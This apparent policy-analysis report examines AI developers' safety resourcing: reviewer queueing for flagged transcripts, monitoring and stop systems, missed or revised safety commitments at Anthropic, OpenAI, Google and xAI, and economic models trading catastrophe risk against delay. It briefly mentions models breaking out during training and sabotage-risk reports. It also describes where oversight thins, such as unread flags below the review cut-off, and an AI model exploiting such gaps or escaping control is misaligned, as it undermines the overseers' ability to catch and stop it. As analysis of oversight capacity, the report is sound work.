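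Monitoring may still take fewer resources than an incident. If monitoring adds 20% to a training job's compute, the compute needed to run the job for two weeks would cover ten weeks of monitoring. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards it was already using for released products would have prevented the break-in. The compute comparison is rough, since chips can do other work during a halt and monitoring might miss the next incident. But it also leaves out the months of engineering that followed, which would add to the resources the incident took.

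Staff also have to be available at all hours. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Once someone decides to intervene, a central stop system halts the model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes before that decision.

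Under this rule, a shortage of reviewers stops research instead of letting a possibly dangerous run continue, which is the safer default. But the rule also gives staff a reason to clear alerts too quickly, especially if most alerts are false and every pause holds up colleagues.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on shift at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Covering all three teams this way would take about 13 people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Having staff work normal days and stay on call at night would take fewer people, but anyone paged during the night would be tired the next day.

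### A hundred thousand flags and fifty cases

People can review only a tiny fraction of what monitoring finds. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach its reviewers. Spending ten minutes on every flagged transcript would require more than 400 full-time reviewers.

The figures don't show whether 50 is the number of cases that deserve human attention or the number that reviewers have time for. This matters because any serious case below the cut-off goes unread. Suppose 20 of the flagged transcripts each week show a serious violation, and the automated ranking puts 90% of those in the top 50. Reviewers would miss two serious violations a week, or about 100 a year, however carefully they read the cases they received.

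OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Better automation can reduce the number of cases that reach people, but the remaining cases are likely to be the ambiguous ones, which take longest. Developers also need people to check a sample of the cases the automated layers dismissed, and those people probably have the same skills as the human reviewers.

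### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Even a reviewer with enough hours for all the work can be too slow, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the delay.

Suppose cases reach one reviewer at random, λ of them per hour on average, and each takes S hours on average. The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = λS of the time. Let W be the average wait before the reviewer starts a case. A case spends W + S hours with the reviewer in total, counting both the wait and the handling. By a result called Little's law, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, which here is λ(W + S). A new case has to wait for all of these, at S hours each, so

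W = λ(W + S) × S = ρ(W + S).

Solving for W gives

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × S.

The table applies this to alerts that take ten minutes on average. Its last column gives the chance that the reviewer hasn't finished with an alert 30 minutes after it arrives. Under the same assumptions, this chance is e^(−(1 − ρ)t/S), where t is the time limit.

| Share of time busy (ρ) | Average wait, in handling times | Average wait for ten-minute alerts | Chance of missing a 30-minute limit |
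|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 23 minutes | 41% |
| 90% | 9 | 90 minutes | 74% |
| 95% | 19 | 190 minutes | 86% |

Increasing a reviewer's load from 90% to 95% adds about 6% more work but more than doubles the wait. If a developer with one reviewer at 90% load applied OpenAI's rule to every alert, about three alerts in four would pause a run, whether or not anything was wrong. The reviewer would have to be busy less than about 23% of the time for fewer than 10% of alerts to miss the limit. Even with no queue, 5% of alerts would exceed the limit, because some take much longer than ten minutes.

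These results assume that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order and is always on duty, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, most cases are short and a few are long, and the time already spent on a case doesn't help predict how much remains, so the derivation can count a half-finished case as a whole one. The formula gives a long-run average and works only if ρ is below 100%, because otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

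Real handling times may vary less or more than this. The wait is then

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S,

where c is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. If every case took exactly the same time, c would be 0 and the wait would halve. If a few investigations dragged on for days and c were 2, the wait would be 2.5 times as long, or nearly six handling times at 70% load. Incidents also tend to come in clusters, since one new model or one newly discovered jailbreak can cause many at once, and this lengthens the wait further.

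### How much capacity should a developer hold back?

The formula is a strong argument for reserve capacity, which is staff time or compute that a developer leaves unassigned to absorb unexpected work. A plan that keeps every specialist 95% busy would probably fail whenever something urgent happened. To keep the average wait no longer than the time it takes to handle one case, a single reviewer needs half their time free.

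Larger teams need to keep a smaller proportion of their time in reserve. If one reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 9 handling times. If two equally skilled reviewers share a queue and are each that busy, the wait falls to 4.3 handling times, and with ten reviewers it is about 0.7. But this works only if any reviewer can take any case. If a developer has ten reviewers but only one biosecurity expert, cases of suspected biological misuse must still wait for that expert.

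The reserve does not have to sit idle either. Suppose urgent alerts take up 10% of a reviewer's time and routine reviews another 80%. If the reviewer always drops routine work for an alert, alerts wait on average only 0.11 times as long as it takes to handle one, the same as if there were no routine work. The routine reviews are delayed instead. A developer can therefore staff its reserve with people who build tools or prepare tests for later models, provided they can stop at short notice. People in the middle of a laboratory trial and evaluators in the last days before a release can't do that. The developer most needs a real reserve in the release window, when it is also most tempted to use that reserve for planned work.

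Keeping staff in reserve for incidents leaves less time for other safety work. If a developer with 40 specialists kept 10% of their time free, it would give up 48 person-weeks a quarter, nearly a third of what interpretability needed in the earlier example. That reserve would cover only about half of that example's incident surge, so the developer would still have to postpone some work in a quarter with a surge that large. No developer appears to have published how much capacity it keeps in reserve, or how often incidents have exhausted it.

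Capabilities research can also serve as a reserve of staff and compute for incident response. When OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, it gained time to secure its systems, and it could in principle have reassigned engineers and chips from the halted runs. A pause can free far more capacity than any safety team could keep unassigned, but the company may still lack specialists it never hired. Managers must also be willing to stop a run that the company badly wants to finish.

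## What have developers done when they could not keep every promise?

A developer that runs short of specialists, chips or time can delay the release, delay or reduce the safety work, reinterpret the promise, rewrite it or fail to keep it. Developers have done all of these since 2024, but they rarely blame a shortage of resources. They more often say that the rule was flawed or that other work mattered more.

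### Delaying or reducing the work

OpenAI delayed a release in August 2026, when it held back Astra until it had stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, contains the clearest case of one safety project displacing another. Anthropic had planned to work out by 15 May 2026 what it would need to run its key systems under extreme security, for example on isolated networks. Ten days before that deadline, it postponed the work to 30 September and used the resources to speed up a broad upgrade of its ordinary security. It expected the upgrade to do more for safety and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

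Anthropic evidently couldn't do both projects at full speed with the resources it had given them. The whole company, with its thousands of employees, might have been able to.

In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly completed the delayed project but had paid little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan, "in favor of other work". It had also red-teamed its arguments for its models' alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it gave no reason.

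Some reductions do little harm. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It stopped routine checks because they had revealed nothing that its existing reviews were missing.

Anthropic tries not to weaken a Roadmap goal simply because it can't meet it, but it accepts changes that reflect a better understanding of the risks. The distinction is sensible, but it gives managers a reason to describe a failure as a change of priorities. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many people worked on each goal.

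### Two small revisions at Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic was three days late with a round of evaluations that its policy required every three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that the delay gave teams time to draw out more of the model's ability. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

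Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is probably the most direct public statement by a developer that one safety promise was taking staff time from other safety work.

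The same revision removed a rare numerical promise about resources, which was to use 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic explained that such specific methods can become outdated. It replaced the fixed input with a required outcome, which was to match the effort that potential attackers would make.

Anthropic made another revision on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's official reason was that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk.

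Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later gave a different reason. Some staff had thought the standard covered technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and Karnofsky thought meeting it on that reading was unrealistic in the time available. The two reasons are compatible, but only Karnofsky's suggests that Anthropic might have missed the standard if it had kept the stricter reading.

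### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out the safeguards required for each level of dangerous capability. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause the model's development and release.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

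| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, subject to the exception for competitors | For its most capable models, delay if needed when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all comparable competitors have strong safeguards |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
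| Models that can automate AI research | Make a case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue the Roadmap's goals and report on the risks |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | Detailed public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic therefore still has firm commitments, but they mostly concern existing safeguards and procedures. An outside reviewer is supposed to check about once a year whether the company has followed the main procedures. Anthropic can also still choose to pause, and in later versions of the policy it states that it would strongly consider doing so even in cases the policy doesn't cover.

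The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so breaking the policy would probably not in itself violate California's SB 53.

### Why did Anthropic rewrite it?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

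In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three related reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

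Anthropic didn't list a shortage of money or staff, and said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. But lack of time was part of the problem with the tests. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, placed more emphasis on staff attention and distorted priorities. He argued that the old policy had focused security work on a few measures, especially protecting model weights, and might have led Anthropic to neglect many smaller improvements. Rigid promises, he added, could also take safety staff away from their most important work and put them on compliance. He thought the requirements for future models were so demanding that staff had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources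 and gradual improvements that would not meet the requirements.

He also described strong pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because concluding otherwise could require a pause. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account is first-hand evidence that safety promises can compete with better safety work, but he was defending a change he had long wanted, and he gave no figures for the staff time involved.

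In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. It promises to make a good argument for safety, but it decides what counts as one. Other critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding, even though the company could rewrite it at any time.

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. They also argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

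They mildly favoured the change, though. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an openly weaker policy to a promise the company wouldn't follow. They suggested that Anthropic could have added a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap, which would have made it easier to check whether the new goals were getting enough resources.

The competition argument is about whether pausing alone would be wise. It doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to keep its promise, because a company can always choose not to train a model it lacks adequate safeguards for. Keeping the promise might have prevented Anthropic from remaining a leading developer. Anthropic may be right that remaining one is better for safety, but it also has a large financial interest in reaching that conclusion.

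Anthropic changed the promise before it had to act on it, which is better than ignoring it later. But it may have had to act soon. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

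The new goals are not binding, but they have had some effect. By October 2026 Anthropic had archived five of the goals it set in February. It counted four as complete, one of them well ahead of schedule, and retired the fifth, on alignment, soon after its target date. This is a reasonable record, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results itself, and the archive leaves out goals that are still in progress.

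### OpenAI's changes to its framework

OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reduced its risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical". Models at the Critical level need adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". That comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds them.

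OpenAI loosened its requirements more clearly by adding an exception for competition. It may now adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception with fewer conditions.

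OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now deals with it through usage rules and misuse investigations. The change probably saved less work than it seemed to, because the EU Code, published three months later, requires OpenAI to examine the risk of harmful manipulation anyway.

Workload did influence one part of the revision. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its evaluations had to keep up. It responded by automating more of them and having experts examine selected risks in depth.

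In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs of Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again to bring together its safeguards for training and release. As announced, the revision would extend the company's promises. It also suggests a gap in the 2025 version, whose rules for safeguards during development applied to Critical models. OpenAI did not put any model in that category until Astra, so it may not have violated this part of its framework when the models broke out in July.

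OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed Astra's rating. Its 18 November overview sets out safeguards for three stages (research, internal use and external release), according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It is unclear whether these safeguards are the promised revision or a step towards it.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI reorganised the people who assessed catastrophic risks. That wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI was doing fewer assessments, since the same people could continue the work in other teams.

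### Late reports and missed deadlines

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It also said it had already tested and red-teamed the model. About three weeks later it published a six-page card, which several outside experts criticised for lacking detail.

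In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments over the model. The company replied that it was fulfilling them. They disagreed partly because the commitments don't set a deadline for publishing test results. But calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk from a model that anyone can use.

If Google really had finished its tests, a shortage of evaluators doesn't explain why the model card was late. Writing the card and getting it approved still took staff time, but Google could have waited three weeks to release the model.

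OpenAI interpreted its promises narrowly the following month. It released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, and said the model was not at the frontier and didn't need a separate one. Skipping the card may be a reasonable way to save effort on less capable models, but a company that decides for itself which models are "frontier" can also avoid work by not calling a model one.

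The Seoul commitments set one firm deadline. Companies were to publish their frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI published only a draft, which applied to models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that May deadline and published the framework in August. It doesn't appear to have explained the delay.

Lack of money probably doesn't explain this missed promise, because a framework is a fairly short document and Cohere, a much smaller company, had published one by the summit. xAI may have lacked people who knew how to write one, or its leaders may have been slow to agree on what to promise. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which had not published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their study, also seem to have given no detailed public explanation.

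### Unable, unwilling or badly specified?

A safety manager can truthfully say that the team was unable to keep a promise, even if the company could have kept it. The work may need more person-weeks than the team has, but no more than the company could provide in total by moving suitable people from other work. In that case, the company chooses whether to keep the promise. The company is unable to keep it by the deadline only if the work needs more than that total.

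The developer with 40 specialists in the earlier example could keep all four commitments if it took six qualified engineers and the missing compute from capabilities research for the quarter. If it didn't, it would be choosing not to keep them all. If nobody else in the company had the right skills, the developer could not keep all four that quarter, although earlier hiring might have prevented this.

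When a company says it had no time to finish its tests or reports, it usually means it had no time before the release date it had chosen.

Some promises are badly specified. Keeping them would do little for safety, or nobody can say what keeping them would require. This explanation for changing a promise is more convincing if staff identified the flaw long before the deadline than if the company discovered it only when the promise became hard to keep. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the February 2026 rewrite a year earlier, which is some evidence that he saw a real design problem, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's leaders agreed to the change.

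Internal records could distinguish the explanations by showing whether safety teams had asked for more staff and compute, and what the company did with those resources instead. OpenAI's refusals to the Superalignment team look like the company's choice, based on what Kahn's sources described, but the 20% pledge was worded so vaguely that it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke it.

The table gives the explanation that best fits the public evidence in each case. These are judgements, and the evidence in the last column could change them.

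| Case | Best explanation | Evidence that could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations, 2024 | A poorly designed schedule that took too much staff time | The company had refused requests for more evaluators |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, 2025 | Unclear wording, and possibly too little time | Earlier plans to protect against insiders, with their costs |
| Anthropic's delayed security project, 2026 | A choice between two safety projects | No one else in the company could have done the work |
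| Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | A choice to stay competitive, with some real design flaws | Records of what leaders expected a pause to cost |
| The gap in OpenAI's framework, 2026 | A badly specified promise | Earlier warnings about risks during testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card, 2025 | A choice of release date | Safety tests were unfinished at release |
| xAI's late framework, 2025 | Unknown, but probably not lack of money | An explanation from the company |

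None of these cases shows that a company as a whole would still have lacked the resources to keep a promise if it had had enough notice and released the model later. The closest case is security against the most capable state attackers, which RAND thought no company could achieve without government help. Companies publish little about the resources their safety teams request, so cases of real inability could still exist. But an outsider who hears that a developer "couldn't" do some safety work should ask whether it could have released the model later.

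## Can a limit on risk and a limit on delay both be guaranteed?

A later release allows more safety work, but a government or developer may have promised to limit the delay, for instance so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator could guarantee both a limit on risk and a limit on delay, given that both depend on the same stock of compute. This appears to be the most direct mathematical treatment of such a conflict. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

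Gan studies two promises. A risk ceiling caps the risk of catastrophe in any month, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline caps how many months later any level of capability may arrive than it would with development at full speed.

Most of the numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its example starts when AI can fully automate coding. At full speed, companies would take another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover during that time. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. The ceiling is about 5% a month for three leading companies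 together, or 1.6% each.

### How the model works

A developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research in shares i, x and s, which add up to 1. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. A dot over a letter means its rate of change per month, and capability grows at the rate

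Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here φ(F) is how productive research is when assisted by a model of capability F, and ε is how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets ε at ½, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. It grows at the rate

Ṡ = a × 0.086 × y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05).

Gan's central assumption is that a, the productivity of safety research, equals 1. At that value, a month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute removes about 8% of all later danger. Because half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, moving all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

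The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

- λ is the hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened already.
- h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use.
- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed, Ḟ, turns it into a monthly danger.
- e^(−S) is the protection from safety knowledge. Each additional 0.69 of S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger.

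If a developer slows down and learns nothing, it spends more months exposed to the state hazard at each level, while the total step hazard stays the same. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if the developer learns enough in the extra time. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and calculates the overall probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H).

### The least time that learning could take

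With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492 a month.

Safety knowledge has to reduce it by that factor, which requires

S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

or about 5.8 halvings. With all compute in safety research and a = 1, S grows by 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months. The developer then needs at least 4.05/0.236, or about 17.2 months. That fits comfortably into 30.

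If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the minimum becomes 17.2/a months. It fits into 30 months only if

a ≥ 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57.

Below this level, the developer can't keep both promises under any plan. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work wouldn't help, because the developer needs the knowledge by the end and can't produce it any faster.

Like the scheduling condition for overloaded periods, this condition can show that a plan is impossible but not that it is workable. The calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety for the entire 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model. It also omits the step hazard and checks only the last model, although every earlier model must stay below the ceiling too.

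### Learn first, then catch up

Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay to show that both promises can sometimes be kept. For 12 months the developer puts all its compute into safety research and makes no progress on capability. By then its total compute has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half its compute a year earlier now takes an eighth. The developer does that research and continues to put the other seven-eighths of its compute into safety. Every later model arrives exactly 12 months late.

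This policy keeps both promises if productivity, a, is at least 0.69, which is 21% above the minimum of 0.57. Most of the gap comes from the step hazard, which doubles the danger of the last stretch of development and so requires one more halving. The rest comes from the compute the developer spends on capability after the first year. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other policy would work.

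| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | Not applicable |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% with the cheapest version |

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% chance at full speed, but that figure assumes a productivity of 1. Full speed would be even more dangerous at 0.69, so the comparison understates how much the policy reduces the risk.

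The 13% loss is also more serious than it sounds, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. It looks small over five years only because compute and model quality grow so fast that the later years account for most of the total. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for the chips the plan relies on, but Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling regardless.

The version with the smallest losses at a productivity of 1 is more realistic. The developer works only on safety for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers still lose about half of their services over the first two years.

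The low risk comes from the policy, not from the two promises. Gan also simulates a developer that slows down only when the hazard reaches the ceiling. At a productivity of 1, this developer keeps both promises, yet the chance of catastrophe is 64.5%, compared with 2% under the 13% version of learn-then-replay. A monthly ceiling lets danger accumulate for as long as development lasts. A cap on total danger over the whole period would avoid this, but the developer would still need enough time to learn.

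### What happens if safety research disappoints?

If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the developer that slows down only at the ceiling would miss its deadline, using almost 33 months of delay instead of 12.

A regulator could instead fix the shares of compute. In one of Gan's examples, capability research gets 7.7% and safety research 25%. Development then takes 30 months however productive safety research is, but the risk depends on that productivity. At a productivity of 1, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 16%. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with dangerous models.

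The shares are commitments about inputs, so a developer can guarantee them whatever its research achieves. It can guarantee both the limit on risk and the limit on delay only if it can rule out the possibility that its research will be very unproductive.

### Who should give up the compute?

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in the same scenario. The regulator tries to minimise risk, again with at most 12 months of delay. The regulator also limits how much customers can lose to 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months' worth.

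Suppose customers give up the compute. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them, so an 11.5% loss in that value lets the customers' share of compute fall from 45% to 0.885² × 45%, or 35.2%. Safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and every new model still arrives on time.

If the developer devotes 14.8% of its compute to safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. To reach 51%, it has to do the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its compute and cutting that to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. Safety knowledge gained early protects all later work, and customers lose less at the start because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

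Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the final model by 0.11 months, or about three days. This gives the developer more time to learn before each new model, so in this scenario the same compute removes 25% more hazard than if it came from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers.

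The size of this last cost depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

| Share of compute that customers can use at the end | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The break-even point is 63.5%. If customers could use more than that, delay does them a lot of harm, so they should give up the compute now. If they could use less, the compute should come from capability research.

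The threshold is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. If the value of services levels off faster than the square root, the threshold can rise above 100%, and the cut should then come from capability research in every case. If the value levels off more slowly, the threshold can fall to about 43%, and the cut should come from customers even if they could use no more than their present share. The square root is Gan's judgement, rather than a measurement, of how much customers value extra services.

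The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because losing a few percentage points then slows it very little. According to Anthropic's registration filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan's conclusion that a company like this should take extra safety compute from capability research is plausible, but the rest of the spending also covers free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

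Both Gan papers assume that an auditor can tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the need for this distinction by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would then also help its competitors.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

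The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control. Gan calls the figures judgements rather than estimates.

The central value for productivity is even less certain. The AI Futures Project guessed that close regulation of risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of an initial 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the calculated productivity would be about 30% lower. Nobody can check either figure, because researchers cannot measure how much a month of safety work reduces the chance of losing control of AI. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk assessment of AI companies contains no numerical estimate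 of risk.

Some of the results change little when the inputs change. If the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, the two productivity limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69, provided the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. If development at full speed takes 36 months, the limits fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, although learn-then-replay then reduces five-year services by 43%.

The results depend much more on whether early safety knowledge still applies to later models. If half of it is lost, learn-then-replay requires a productivity of 1.07, which is above Gan's central assumption. Some loss seems likely, since Anthropic has warned that applying interpretability methods to a new model may take longer than the time available before its release.

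The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this by comparing 12-month pauses that start at different times. Starting immediately is best if safety research stays equally productive and its results last. If the research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then improves the result by only 3 percentage points.

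Neither paper accounts for staff time, which could reverse the main result. If a developer had only enough safety researchers to use 20% of its compute, learning could be at most 1.5 times as fast as usual, instead of 2.74 times. By Gan's formula, the developer would then need about 31 months to make the final model safe enough, even at a productivity of 1, but it would have only 30. It couldn't keep both promises, and buying more chips wouldn't help.

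Gan also assumes that a single developer obeys the rules and that its rival doesn't react. Two companion papers by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), extend the model to a race between companies and to agreements between countries.

Neither of the two main papers seems to have received a published reply yet, but other economists have modelled the same trade-off differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model competing companies that choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Giving each company more resources always makes AI with general human-level abilities arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the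 market. A developer that buys more chips because its safety teams are short of them might therefore use the new chips to move faster instead.

According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner find that faster progress is often safer in the long run because people spend less time in dangerous phases. This seems to contradict Gan's conclusion, but Gan's equations include the same effect in the state hazard. The disagreement is mostly about how much safety people gain from the extra time, which again depends on how productive safety research is.

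### From one kind of safety work to four commitments

Gan treats safety research as a single activity that includes interpretability, testing and evaluation. A developer with separate commitments can't substitute one for another as freely, because a breakthrough in interpretability doesn't complete a legally required evaluation.

The minimum-time test still works for several commitments, as long as each requires a definite result. Suppose a developer using its whole safety capacity on one task at a time would need 8 months for evaluations, 6 for red-teaming and 12 for interpretability (the numbers are invented). If progress is proportional to resources and the teams share no work, the total is 26 months. With 30 months available, the developer can keep all three commitments if its productivity is at least 26/30, or about 87%, of what it expects. If incidents take up a tenth of its capacity,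 only 27 months remain, and the required productivity rises to about 96%.

The advice to learn early suits some commitments better than others. A developer can build test software or interpretability tools before it has the model it wants to test, and it may be able to use them on several models. It can't evaluate or red-team a model that doesn't exist yet. Monitoring and incident response have to continue as long as the models are running, and they provide more protection now than knowledge for later. A year of safety research at the start would therefore reduce the pressure just before a release, but much of the promised work would still have to be done then.

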